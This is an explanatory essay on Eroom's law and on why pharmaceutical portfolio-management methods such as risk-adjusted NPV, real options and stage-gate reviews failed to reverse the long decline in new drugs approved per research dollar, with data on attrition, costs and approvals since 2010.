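# Eroom's law and the failure of portfolio management to restore drug research productivity

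## How drugs are developed and how companies choose among projects

Eroom's law is the observation that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) takes the nine-year figure from a 2012 analysis by Jack Scannell and colleagues. At that rate, the number of new drugs per billion dollars fell roughly 80- to 100-fold over the sixty years. This is a crude measure of research efficiency because it counts a cure and a marginally better antacid equally.

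The fall is puzzling because much that should have made drug research cheaper improved over the same period. Biologists learned to read genes, chemists learned to make large numbers of compounds, and companies began using robots to test them. Management also became more professional. Large companies adopted portfolio management, many of them in the 1990s. These are the methods by which a company values, ranks, funds and stops its research projects as a set. A company that chooses projects better should get more drugs for its money, yet research efficiency kept falling until 2010. Either the methods did little to improve the choices, or they helped but something else outweighed the benefit.

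### From target to approved drug

A project usually starts from a target, the molecule in the body (most often a protein) that the drug is meant to act on. A good target has to matter in the disease and be "druggable". *Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011) calls a target druggable if a drug can reach it and then produce a biological response that researchers can measure. Some of the best clues to good targets come from human genetics. For example, mutations in a sodium channel called NaV1.7 leave some people insensitive to pain and others oversensitive to it, which is a strong hint that a drug acting on the channel would change how much pain people feel.

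Next, researchers try to confirm that the target does what they think it does. One standard way is to breed mice without the relevant gene. Mice that lack a receptor called P2X7, for instance, do not develop the heightened sensitivity that normally follows inflammation or nerve damage, but their ordinary sense of pain stays intact. This is good evidence about mice, but it cannot establish whether blocking P2X7 relieves pain in people. A company may spend years and many millions before it finds out.

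After choosing a target, the company looks for a molecule that acts on it. In high-throughput screening, machines test a library of compounds against the target in plastic plates with 384 or 1,536 wells. A compound that shows the desired activity in both the first test and a retest is called a hit. Hits make poor drugs because, according to *Past, Present, and Future Perspectives on Computer-Aided Drug Design Methodologies* (2023), they typically work only at micromolar concentrations and tend to act on other proteins as well. Chemists modify them until they work at nanomolar concentrations, around a thousand times lower, and act fairly selectively. The improved molecule is called a lead, and further rounds of chemistry turn the best lead into a candidate for development.

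Then come animal tests, which look for signs that the candidate works and for signs that it poisons. Before giving it to any person, a company must file an application with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that contains the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details and the trial plans. The FDA's *Step 3: Clinical Research* gives the agency 30 days to object, and describes the trials that follow:

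- Phase I takes several months and 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers. It finds out how much of the drug the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are.
- Phase II takes up to two years and as many as several hundred patients. It gives the first real look at whether the drug does anything for the disease, though the FDA regards these trials as too small to prove a benefit.
- Phase III takes one to four years and 300 to 3,000 patients. It is there to show a benefit in a defined group of patients and to catch rarer side effects.

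To sell the drug, a company then needs adequate data from two large controlled trials, and the FDA reviews the whole file. Schuhmacher and colleagues use an estimate of about 14 years from the start of discovery to launch.

### Why most of the money goes on failures

Most drug candidates fail or are abandoned during development. The industry calls this attrition, and it dominates the economics of drug development. In 2014 the benchmarking organisation CMR International published the share of molecules that survive each step, and Schuhmacher and colleagues reproduce its figures. Those shares can be used to calculate how many molecules a company has to put into each step to get one drug at the end.

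| Step | What the company learns | Typical length | Molecules entering per drug launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | Is it safe enough to try in people? | 1 year | 20 |
| Phase I | What dose can people tolerate? | 1.5 years | 13 |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 2.5 years | 6 |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large controlled trial? | 2.5 years | 1.5 |
| Regulatory review | Does the regulator accept the evidence? | 1.5 years | 1.1 |

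(CMR's intervals run from one "first dose" to the next, so they match the phases only approximately.)

Nineteen of every twenty molecules that start animal toxicity tests fail, as do five of every six that reach human trials. Each phase costs more than the one before it, so the few late failures are expensive, and the many early ones add up. Drugs fail in Phase III regularly. *Portfolio Management in New Drug Development* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2014) cites a count of 132 such failures between 1994 and 2004, 19 of them at Pfizer. Drugs that fail in Phase II or III most often do so because they do not work. One analysis cited by Schuhmacher and colleagues attributes 56% of these failures to lack of efficacy and 28% to safety.

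A widely used estimate from 2010, which Schuhmacher and colleagues also cite, puts the out-of-pocket cost of one new drug at $873 million, including failures. Discovery and animal work account for $281 million, clinical trials for $548 million and the final submission for $44 million. Including the return that the money could have earned elsewhere during those 14 years roughly doubles the total, to $1.78 billion. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a systematic review from 2026, attributes about 75% of the cost of a new drug to candidates that failed.

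Published success rates differ widely. In *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021), the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, says that about 12% of drugs entering clinical trials reach the market. CMR's figures imply 7.5%. The FDA's guide says that roughly 70% of drugs pass Phase I, 33% pass Phase II and 25–30% pass Phase III, which implies that about 6% pass all three. The FDA's Phase III figure looks odd next to CMR's 72%, though different samples and definitions may explain some of the gap. Even these industry averages over large numbers of drugs differ by a factor of two, and a company valuing a single molecule has much less evidence to work from.

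### Putting a value on a project

A large company faces this problem with many projects at once. At the end of 2010, by Ding and colleagues' count, the British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had 147 projects in 13 disease areas. Of these, 34 were in Phase I, 56 in Phase II and 36 in Phase III, and the rest were awaiting approval or had just been approved. GSK was spending over $6 billion a year on research and development, and it had to decide which projects got more money, which got less and which got none.

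The standard tool is risk-adjusted net present value. Ordinary net present value adds up a project's future cash flows, with costs as negative numbers, and shrinks each one according to how far off it is. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar that arrives in 14 years is worth about 26 cents today. The risk-adjusted version also multiplies each cash flow by the chance that the project survives long enough for it to happen:

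rNPV = Σ pₜ × CFₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here CFₜ is the cash flow in year *t*, *r* is the discount rate and pₜ is the probability that the project is still active in year *t*. The probability applies to costs as well as revenues, because a company that abandons a drug after Phase II does not pay for Phase III.

*Deals of a feather*, a 2024 study of research partnerships, traces most valuation methods in the biotechnology and drug business to either this calculation or decision trees. The calculation is still in everyday use. *Assessing the Early Economic Feasibility of a Curative Gene Therapy*, published in March 2026, applies it month by month to a proposed treatment for multiple sclerosis, with four points at which the project can fail and a 10.1% chance of passing all four.

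Two hypothetical projects show how the method works and where it is fragile. All figures are already discounted, and the company pays the full cost up front. Project A costs $100 million, has a 12% chance of success and is worth $2 billion if it succeeds. Project B costs $40 million, has a 25% chance of success and is worth $500 million if it succeeds.

- A: 0.12 × $2,000m − $100m = $140m
- B: 0.25 × $500m − $40m = $85m

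A has the higher value. But research money is limited, so the sensible ranking is by value per dollar of whatever is scarce, and on that measure B wins, with $2.13 of net value per dollar spent against $1.40 for A. With $100 million to spend, a company can fund A and expect to gain $140 million. Or it can fund two projects like B for $80 million, expect to gain $170 million and still have $20 million in hand. (If the bottleneck is chemists or trial sites instead of cash, the same division works with those underneath.)

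Now suppose that A's true chance of success is 5%. Its net value is then 0.05 × $2,000m − $100m, which is zero. An analyst who estimated the chance at 12% could do all the arithmetic correctly and still recommend spending $100 million on a project with no expected net gain.

A much smaller mistake than that is enough to change the ranking. If B's true chance of success is 19% instead of 25%, A comes out ahead per dollar. Telling a 19% success rate from a 25% one with reasonable confidence would take the results of about 200 comparable projects. No company has that many for a new kind of drug, and the results would take a decade to come in anyway. Companies therefore can't check the probabilities behind the ranking when they choose between projects.

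The problem is worst at the start, when a project has not yet found a molecule to test and even the date of the first trial is a guess. Svennebring and Wikberg (2013), in *Net present value approaches for drug discovery*, extend the method to such projects by averaging over the possible start dates, weighted by probability. This accounts for the uncertainty about timing, but it requires someone to estimate another set of probabilities.

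### The right to stop

Treating A as a single $100 million bet understates its value, because drug development comes in stages and a company can quit between them. Suppose A consists of a $20 million trial with a 30% chance of success, followed by an $80 million trial with a 40% chance. The overall chance of success is still 12%, but the company pays for the second trial only if the first succeeds, so the expected cost drops from $100 million to $44 million. The option to stop therefore adds $56 million to A's expected net value, raising it from $140 million to $196 million.

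A decision tree diagrams this reasoning, with a branch for each choice and each possible result. Real options analysis also treats the freedom to delay, expand or abandon a project as an asset with its own price, like a stock option. *Ideometrics* (2025), a survey of methods for ranking ideas, credits the concept to the economist Stewart Myers, who argued in 1977 that ordinary net present value undervalues investments because it ignores this flexibility.

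The extra $56 million depends entirely on the small trial being informative. If the trial passed 30% of molecules at random, those that passed would still have only a 12% chance of working, and the project's value would fall to 0.3 × ($240m − $80m) − $20m, or $28 million. The company would do far better to skip the trial. Even a careful system of checkpoints can therefore reduce a project's value if its tests are bad enough, and the company cannot tell from the decision tree whether they are.

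Option reasoning can also lead companies to continue weak projects. The Congressional Budget Office points out that a company will not necessarily cancel a drug whose likely future costs exceed its likely value, because new information might raise that value. This is sound economics, but a project leader can also use it to argue to the committee that a failing drug should continue.

### Scores, balance and reviews

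Companies use scoring models for considerations that are hard to value in money. *A systematic approach targets next generation drugs*, by the consultancy Kepner-Tregoe, describes one that the firm built for a client. Managers agreed on objectives such as medical need, market potential, feasibility and cost, gave each a weight, and scored every project against them.

*Repurposed drug prioritization pipeline for a multi‐arm platform trial* (2026) gives an academic example, in which a panel helped pick existing drugs to test against Alzheimer's disease. Each member ranked the compounds privately, giving three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. To limit favouritism, the organisers mostly had members present compounds they had not ranked in the earlier round. The core trial team made the final decision. This is a sensible way to collect opinions, but a panel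 that is wrong about Alzheimer's biology will still rank the wrong drugs highly.

Companies also try to balance the portfolio as a whole. According to Ding and colleagues, they usually use bubble charts, which plot projects by risk and return, and "strategic buckets", which set aside money for different types of project. Spreading money across projects makes a company safer. If each project has a 12% chance of success and the projects are independent, the chance of ending up with nothing is 88% with one project, 28% with ten and about 2% with thirty. But projects aimed at the same target tend to fail together, and Schuhmacher and colleagues note that many companies pursue the same targets and diseases. *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections* (2021) lists more than half a dozen competing measures of a portfolio's overall risk, none of them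 commonly accepted.

Diversifying a portfolio protects shareholders from a bad decade, but it does not directly improve research efficiency, because it does not make any molecule more likely to work. Ten projects that each have a 12% chance of success yield 1.2 drugs on average, whether one company owns them all or ten companies own one each.

Companies choose among projects at regular reviews. GSK's system around 2012 is a well-documented example. Slides by Patrick Vallance, then its head of medicines discovery and development, describe two boards. One funded small research units for three years at a time and could withdraw the money if they underperformed. The other made decisions on individual drugs from the middle of Phase II through to launch, and moved money between units every year. Pink Sheet's *GSK Offers a Window Into Attempts at Biotech-like R&D* (2012) reports that one unit passed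 its review and received another three years of funding.

Many companies were less orderly. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive described research organisations with fixed annual budgets that rarely cancelled projects and instead waited for them to fail. In practice, department heads set the priorities by how they assigned their staff, although nobody had decided that they should.

### How the methods spread and what they promised

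Forecasting the odds of research success is older than the 1990s boom in portfolio management. Balthasar, Boschi and Menke published an article on it, "Calling the shots in R&D", in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1978. *How Bayer Makes Decisions to Develop New Drugs* later cited that article. The basic idea was therefore in print for more than half the period in which research efficiency fell.

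Merck made the use of option valuation in drug research famous. Ding and colleagues date the industry's shift towards real options to the 1990s, citing a 1994 *Harvard Business Review* interview with Judy Lewent, Merck's finance chief, about the company's use of the method. By 2000 her department had great influence over the laboratories. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told the magazine *CFO* that Lewent and her staff of 750 "make decisions about which developmental-product projects to fund".

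The best-known case is SmithKline Beecham, which was formed by merger in the late 1980s and is now part of GSK. A lecture on the case at HSTalks describes the company's old system as an adversarial "project champion" process in which each team leader pitched for money. Only the champions fully understood their own projects, so senior managers had no good way to test their claims. One manager suggested that some champions used figures to mislead.

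Paul Sharpe and Tom Keelin described the replacement in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1998. As R&D Today, a site run by a British research management association, summarises their article, it worked like this:

1. Each team had to submit four plans instead of one: carry on as now, do more with a bigger budget, do less with a smaller one, or close the project and save as much as possible of what it had learned.
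2. Analysts gathered the same set of information on every project and valued each one with decision trees, giving a high and a low figure instead of a single number. The selection panel argued over these valuations until everyone was content.
3. An independent group inside the company put together a portfolio and took it to the panel, which could then discuss the overall mix without reopening the valuations.

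Asking for four plans makes it harder for a team to treat its budget as all or nothing, and settling the valuations first stops people from adjusting the numbers once they see which projects are losing. Participants accepted the process as fair. The new portfolio was projected to improve return on assets threefold.

*Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (Menke, 2013) reports a still larger claim, that the effort cost several million dollars and raised the portfolio's expected value by $2.6 billion. Menke, who had worked on the 1978 article and was a veteran portfolio consultant by 2013, puts the return at around a thousand to one. EVERSANA, a consultancy that sells this kind of advice and had an executive who worked on the case, says that the same team took similar methods to most major drug companies during the 1990s and that "huge value was unlocked".

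The $2.6 billion, however, is the difference between two forecasts, both based on the company's own valuations. Rearranging a portfolio to maximise a calculated value will raise that value whether or not the probabilities behind it are accurate. Selection makes the problem worse, because the projects that look best on paper include a disproportionate share of those whose chances were overestimated. Menke distinguishes expected from realised value, and thinks it almost impossible to trace realised value back to portfolio management. The case is decent evidence that a company can make its decisions more orderly and less political, but weak evidence that this company got more drugs as a result.

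In the early 2000s, Wyeth set out to centralise decisions about research resources. At about the same time, GSK split its drug development into small, focused units, hoping to increase accountability.

### Practice since 2010

Companies that have a portfolio method don't always use it well. Menke surveyed 44 organisations, ten of them from the drug industry, on 50 recommended portfolio practices. Participants estimated how often and how well they followed each practice, and Menke multiplied the two estimates to get a score. The highest average was 73%, for moving projects through formal decision gates. Scores fell as low as 36%, and nearly half of the practices averaged below 50%.

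Drug companies took five of the top eleven places in Menke's survey of portfolio management, even though the industry's research efficiency had fallen for the previous sixty years. This suggests that the decline can't be explained simply by companies having hardly tried portfolio management properly. But the survey is weak evidence either way, because most of the people who scored the process also ran it, and Menke had sought out organisations that took it seriously.

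Menke also presents a chart in which drug companies with the best portfolio practices outperform both the wider stock market and an index of drug company shares. This is the closest the pro-management literature comes to evidence of outcomes, and it is weak. Share prices respond to marketing, patents and mergers as well as to research, and a company that is already doing well can afford a bigger portfolio department.

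There is better evidence that companies learned to abandon projects sooner. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite a finding that the average time from starting a project to abandoning it in clinical trials fell from 4.7 years to 3.3. Quicker decisions save money on each failure. Whether the decisions were also better depends on how many of the abandoned drugs would have worked, which is very hard to know because their testing was never finished.

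*Understanding biopharmaceutical investment decision-making* (Hofer, Radu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent study of how people in the business make investment decisions. It is based on interviews in the summer of 2024 with 19 investors and companies, seven of them drug companies and the rest mostly venture capital funds. All agreed that expected revenue drives how much they invest, but none treated a positive net present value as enough on its own. The companies also weighed medical need, early evidence, disease area and regulatory demands, and the financial investors said they do not generally trust net present value calculations at early stages. The sample is small, and the interviewees had a stake in the subject because the study was partly about whether a US law on drug prices would deter investors, but they had little reason to distort their answers about how they use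 net present value.

Most of the financial investors instead want to get back at least three times what they put in. Of the two invented projects, they would accept B, which has an expected payoff of 3.1 times its cost, and reject A, which has one of 2.4 times. This rule is a crude way to allow for inflated probabilities, and it excludes A even when the 12% probability is correct.

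## New drugs per billion dollars since 1950

The number of drugs that reach the market is the longest-running measure of whether better project selection worked. Eroom's law is based on that number divided by what companies spent on research. Both figures have problems, most of which matter little for the decline up to 2010 but a good deal for what has happened since.

### Building the series

Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and three colleagues published the series in 2012. For each year, they divided the number of new drugs that the FDA approved, from any company, by the research and development spending of the members of PhRMA, the trade association of the larger drug companies in the United States, adjusted for general inflation. They counted both small molecules and biologics, which are large-molecule drugs made by living cells. On a logarithmic scale, where a constant percentage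 decline looks like a straight line, the result falls from 1950 to 2010 with surprisingly few interruptions.

The 2012 paper gives a fall of about 80-fold over 60 years, or one halving every nine and a half years. Rounding that to nine years makes 6.7 halvings, a fall of about 100-fold. Scannell rounds the fall to 100-fold in a later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. At either rate, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought 7 to 7.5% less each year than the year before.

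New drugs per billion dollars fell almost entirely because spending rose. The FDA approved 1,222 new drugs between 1950 and 2008, an average of 21 a year, and it approved 21 in 2008. If approvals stay flat, a hundredfold fall in drugs per dollar requires a hundredfold rise in real spending, which is what 8% annual growth produces over 60 years. Eroom's law therefore means that the industry spent 8% more each year and got the same number of new drugs, and the puzzle is why spending per drug rose so much.

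According to the Congressional Budget Office, spending by PhRMA members rose from about $5 billion in 1980 to $38 billion in 2000 and $83 billion in 2019, in 2019 dollars. It grew by nearly 11% a year up to 2000 and by about 4% a year afterwards. The period of faster growth includes the decade in which large companies took up portfolio management.

### What could be wrong with it

Scannell and colleagues measured the rate of decline over different ten-year periods and found it much the same in each. A single shock, such as one new law, should instead produce one drop and then a level line. The main interruption to the decline is a bump in the mid-1990s. Approvals peaked at just over 50 in 1996, four years after Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and much of the peak probably came from the agency clearing a backlog.

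They also tried different delays between spending and approval, including one of five years, because companies spend money on a drug long before it is approved. The slope hardly changed, but this is a weak check because a delay cannot change the slope when spending grows steadily. If spending grows at a constant rate *g*, spending *L* years ago equals today's spending divided by (1 + *g*)ᴸ, which is the same proportion in every year. Using the earlier figure therefore raises every point by the same percentage, which is 47% with 8% growth and a five-year delay. The choice of delay starts to matter when growth becomes uneven, which happened just as the trend broke.

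Some of the known flaws in the data cause the published figures to understate the decline. The spending figures cover only PhRMA members, while the drug count covers every company. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that PhRMA members have accounted for 75–85% of the industry's spending since 2008. If their share was close to 100% in 1950 and had fallen to 75% by 2010, the real decline was about 133-fold instead of 100-fold. The number of drugs in the early years is also uncertain. The FDA's present records show 227 new drugs for 1951 to 1962, but a list that Congress received in 1974 had 360, and it is hard to determine why the other 133 are missing. Using the older list would raise the starting point by nearly 60%.

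The most serious objection is that the decline is overstated. The economist Cockburn, looking at the drop in approvals after 1996, concluded that observers greatly exaggerated the decline, largely because they corrected spending for general inflation and not for the rising price of research itself. Scientists' pay and the cost of running a trial can rise faster than prices in general. If the price of a given amount of research rose 3% a year faster, the difference would compound to a factor of about six over 60 years, and a 100-fold fall in drugs per dollar would become a 17-fold fall in drugs per unit of research.

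That correction would be large, but it would still leave a large fall. It also may not be the right one. If chemists' salaries rise because everyone's salaries rise, the extra cost is not evidence of how well companies do research. But if a trial costs more because it now enrols three times as many patients, the company is doing more research per drug, and a price index should not remove that increase. Cockburn still thought the rising cost per drug was a cause for concern.

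The series gives every drug equal weight and counts an approval in 1955 the same as one in 2005, although before 1962 a company did not have to prove to the FDA that its drug worked. Scannell compares datasets of this kind to Frankenstein's monster and adds that the value of new drugs is extremely uneven. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 let billions of people go back to normal life, while most new drugs bring small gains. Those vaccines do not appear in the FDA's usual yearly count, because a different centre within the agency reviews them. Years of healthy life gained would be a better measure of output, but nobody can measure them precisely, because doctors spend decades learning how best to use a drug, and surgery and diagnosis change in the meantime.

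None of this makes the industry's record up to 2010 a good one. To offset even a tenfold fall in new drugs per billion dollars, the average drug of 2010 would have to be ten times as valuable as the average drug of 1950, and the 1950s produced some of the first effective drugs for psychosis, depression and high blood pressure.

### Flat output inside companies

The number of new drugs per year was also flat at individual companies. Merck, Lilly and Roche won the most approvals between 1950 and 2008, with 56, 51 and 50 respectively. Plotted against time, each of their running totals is close to a straight line, with no visible change in slope after the big mergers. Merck, the most productive, averaged just under one new drug a year. Many large companies estimated that they needed two or three a year to meet their growth targets, but none ever came close.

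The scatter around those lines resembles a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate. Under such a process, a company averaging 0.95 drugs a year would have no approvals in 39% of years and three or more in about 7%. A company can therefore have two years without an approval and then a year with several, even if nothing about its research has changed.

This makes it very hard to judge a reform by its results. A company that averages one new drug a year might adopt a better way of choosing projects that raises its true rate by half. It would then have to count approvals for nearly 30 years to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck at the conventional 5% significance threshold. If the true gain were a quarter, it would need more than a century. No chief executive will wait that long, and the company will probably have merged with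 another within ten years. A portfolio method could therefore have brought respectable gains at a single company that no one could detect in its approvals.

The straight lines show that none of these companies found a way to improve its research faster than its problems became harder for long. They don't prove that nothing the companies did made any difference. A company that became twice as good at research while its remaining problems became twice as hard would also have a straight line, as would one for which neither changed.

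### Falling research productivity in other fields

Research has become more expensive per result in other fields too. The best-known evidence is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. For most fields, they divided the growth rate of some useful output by the number of researchers working on it. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

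The leading example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, which means research productivity halved roughly every ten years. In the American economy as a whole, it halved about every 13 years, by the paper's estimate.

The name "Eroom" somewhat overstates the contrast between drugs and chips, because Moore's law describes how good chips became regardless of cost, while Eroom's law describes results per dollar. Measured by results per unit of research, chips declined nearly as fast as drugs. The comparison isn't exact, because Bloom and colleagues measured a growth rate for chips and the 2012 series counts drugs. The real difference is that chip makers got exponential improvement by steadily increasing their research, whereas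 drug companies did the same and got about as many new drugs each year as before.

Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity for new drugs and found that it was about five times lower in 2014 than in 1970. That is a halving about every 20 years, slower than Eroom's law predicts, mostly because their series ends after a partial recovery. From 1970 to the low point in 2007, productivity fell about elevenfold, or by half every 11 years. They also adjusted for wages instead of general prices, which partly answers Cockburn's objection, but this seems to have affected the result less than the end date did.

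If fields without a drug regulator or cheap generic competitors show similar declines, explanations specific to the drug industry are unlikely to account for the whole decline in drug research productivity. Scannell would dispute a general explanation, though. In his view, ideas for new drugs are still easy to find, even for diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, but finding the few that work is expensive.

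### The turn after 2010

Around 2010 the line stopped falling. The FDA approved an average of 38 new drugs a year from 2010 to 2019, 60% more than in the decade before. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) gives the count for each of the last ten full years:

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 46 | 59 | 48 | 53 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 50 | 46 |

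These figures leave out vaccines, gene therapies and other products that the agency's biologics centre reviews. Including them raises the 2025 count from 46 to 58.

This year looks stronger. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) listed 46 drugs by 9 October, as many as in all of last year. Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), an unofficial tracker of the agency's list, listed 57 by 24 November, including ten approved that month. At this year's average pace, the total would reach about 63, more than the 59 approved in 2018.

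Approvals averaged 46.5 a year from 2016 to 2025. If approvals arrived at random around a constant rate, a typical year would differ from the average by about seven. The 37 approvals in 2022, which caused some alarm at the time, are within the normal range, and so is the record set in 2018. The 22 in 2016 are too few to explain by chance alone. A total of 63 this year would be high for chance alone, but not extremely so. Otherwise the table looks like a plateau, with an average of 45.6 for 2016–2020 and 47.4 for 2021–2025. The number of new drugs roughly doubled in the first half of the 2010s and then stayed about the same, at least until this year.

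By a rough calculation from the Congressional Budget Office's figures, the number of new drugs per billion dollars was about the same in 2019 as in 2000. The FDA approved about 24 drugs a year in the 2000s, and PhRMA members spent $38 billion in 2000, which gives about 0.6 drugs per billion dollars. In 2019 the FDA approved 48 drugs and PhRMA members spent $83 billion, which again gives about 0.6. If Eroom's law had held for those 19 years, the 2019 figure would have been about 0.15.

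The assumed delay between spending and approval affects the trend after 2010, though it made no difference to the slope before then. According to the Congressional Budget Office, spending was flat from 2008 to 2014 and then rose by nearly 50% between 2015 and 2019. Dividing the 48 drugs approved in 2019 by that year's spending gives 0.6 per billion dollars, while dividing them by 2015 spending gives nearly 0.9. The same approvals can thus show a clear recovery or hardly any, depending on the delay assumed.

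Scannell described a modest uptick in the OECD essay, but in the more recent *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he told Lubroth that the ratio had stopped getting worse and had "bumped around flat" since 2010. The second description seems safer. Small companies outside PhRMA now produce many of the new drugs, so dividing the count of all new drugs by PhRMA members' spending overstates recent productivity.

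### Why it turned, and for whom

The standard explanation of the upturn comes from a 2020 analysis by Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues. Three of the four worked for the Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies and paid for the research. As Scannell summarises it, modern genetics made it easier to match a disease mechanism with the patients who have it. This works best for rare diseases with a simple genetic basis, for which researchers can build laboratory models that predict fairly well what a drug will do in people. *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) lists other possible causes from the same literature, including smaller trials that test a mechanism directly and a shift towards "truth-seeking", which means running a project to find out early whether it works rather than to keep it advancing.

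Ringel and colleagues also found that the number of eligible patients per new drug had fallen as approvals rose, partly because companies had turned to rare diseases. The upturn therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more patients are treated per dollar. If a company gets twice as many drugs for its money but each suits half as many people, it treats no more patients per dollar than before. Of the 46 drugs that the FDA approved in 2025, half had orphan designation, a status for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. The other 23 were one fewer than the yearly average for all new drugs in the 2000s, including orphan drugs.

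Counting patients can undervalue drugs for rare diseases. A drug that saves the lives of 5,000 children may well be worth more than the ninth drug for high cholesterol, and patients with rare diseases often have no other treatment. But the original series measured an industry that aimed mostly at common diseases, and there is little sign that research productivity has recovered for those.

There is also little sign of a recovery at the largest companies. Schuhmacher and colleagues divided research spending at 16 of them, from Pfizer to Novo Nordisk, by the number of new drugs launched, a method they credit to Bernard Munos. Between 2001 and 2020, the companies spent $1.54 trillion and launched 251 drugs, or about $6.2 billion per drug. That is more than double the usual estimates of what a new drug costs, partly because those estimates omit items such as trials after approval, patents and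 overheads.

An average over 20 years hides the direction of travel, but the paper's yearly figures are enough to work it out:

| Period | Research spending | New drugs | Spending per drug | Same, using spending of the previous five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | $250bn | 50 | $5.0bn | – |
| 2006–2010 | $391bn | 44 | $8.9bn | $5.7bn |
| 2011–2015 | $424bn | 89 | $4.8bn | $4.4bn |
| 2016–2020 | $477bn | 68 | $7.0bn | $6.2bn |

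The only good half-decade was 2011 to 2015, and most of the gain then disappeared. The poor year of 2016 explains only part of that decline. Only two of the companies, Gilead and Novartis, had 20-year averages below $4 billion.

Over the same period the 16 companies' share of all new drugs fell from 76% to 25%. The rise in approvals therefore came mainly from other, mostly smaller companies. Many of those have only a handful of projects, so they can hardly owe their success to balancing a large portfolio. The large companies, with the most elaborate systems for choosing among projects, took part in the upturn for about five years. (They also bought a good deal of what they launched. Of the 251 drugs, 113 came from licences or from acquiring another company before approval.)

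Spending has since picked up again. *A Decade of Drug Development* (Aitken, 2024) reports that large companies spent $87 billion on research in 2014 and $163 billion in 2023. Their average yearly spending was 37% higher in 2021–2023 than in 2016–2020, and general inflation explains less than half of that increase. Approvals rose by only 4% between 2016–2020 and 2021–2025. Companies can record the purchase of an unfinished drug as research spending, so a jump in a single year may not reflect more laboratory work. Still, the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar has probably fallen slightly this decade, and this year's approvals will only partly reverse the decline.

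Other broad measures also point to stagnation. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers the 200 largest companies and more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023, puts the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion. It finds that efficiency has stabilised but shows no lasting recovery, mainly because so many drugs still fail in late trials. According to Fierce Pharma's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026), the number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, then fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026. These totals include approved drugs in trials for new uses, and a change in how the data firm Citeline collects its figures probably inflated the 2025 number. Even so, the pipeline nearly quadrupled while yearly approvals only doubled, which is further evidence against a recovery.

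### Forecast returns at large companies

The industry prospered through most of the decline because each drug earned more, even as companies got fewer drugs for their money. According to Scannell, profits grew fast enough to cover rising research costs until about 2000, but not afterward. The industry's net income was about twice its research spending in the early 1960s, but research spending is now larger.

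The consultancy Deloitte has tracked this side of the problem since 2010 by estimating an internal rate of return for large drug companies. This is the yearly interest rate that a company's research spending would have to earn to match the profits it leads to. If all the profit came in 14 years after the spending, a return of 10% would mean getting back $3.80 for each dollar, and a return of 1.2% would mean getting back $1.18. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* and Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* between them give these figures:

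| Year | Forecast return | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% | Blockbuster drugs with very large markets |
| 2019 | 1.5% | Higher costs and lower expected sales per drug |
| 2021 | 6.8% | Covid-19 vaccines and treatments in late trials |
| 2022 | 1.2% | Those products reached the market and left the calculation |
| 2024 | 5.9% | New drugs for obesity and diabetes |
| 2025 | 7.0% | More of the same |
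| 2025, without those drugs | 2.9% | |

These figures are forecasts of financial returns by Deloitte, a consultancy, rather than counts of new drugs. Deloitte takes each company's late-stage projects, applies outside forecasts of their sales, adjusts for the chance of failure and compares the result with what the company spent. This is essentially the companies' own risk-adjusted valuation method applied to a whole pipeline, and it has the same weakness.

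The method can also show lower returns after research succeeds, because it counts only drugs in the pipeline and drops them on approval. The fall to 1.2% in 2022 came right after one of the industry's greatest successes, and Deloitte calls it partly a statistical artefact. The group of companies also grew from 12 to 20, according to Deloitte, so the 10.1% and 7.0% figures aren't fully comparable.

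The recovery since 2022 depends on one class of drugs. GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and some newer ones also act on a second hormone, GIP. They account for 38% of the income Deloitte projects from the 2025 pipeline. Without them, the return falls to 2.9%, lower than the 3.8% for 2024 with the same exclusion. The exclusion covers the whole class, including its uses in diabetes, heart failure and liver disease, so "without obesity drugs" describes it only loosely.

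This exclusion is a little unfair, because drug research has always depended on a few very successful drugs, and removing the best sellers would have lowered the 2010 figure too. The median company's forecast return is a better guide to how the rest are doing. It was 3.8% in 2024 and 4.0% in 2025, so the median company has largely missed the boom. The average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, but returns can rise despite higher costs per drug when a few drugs sell extremely well.

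### Has the law ended?

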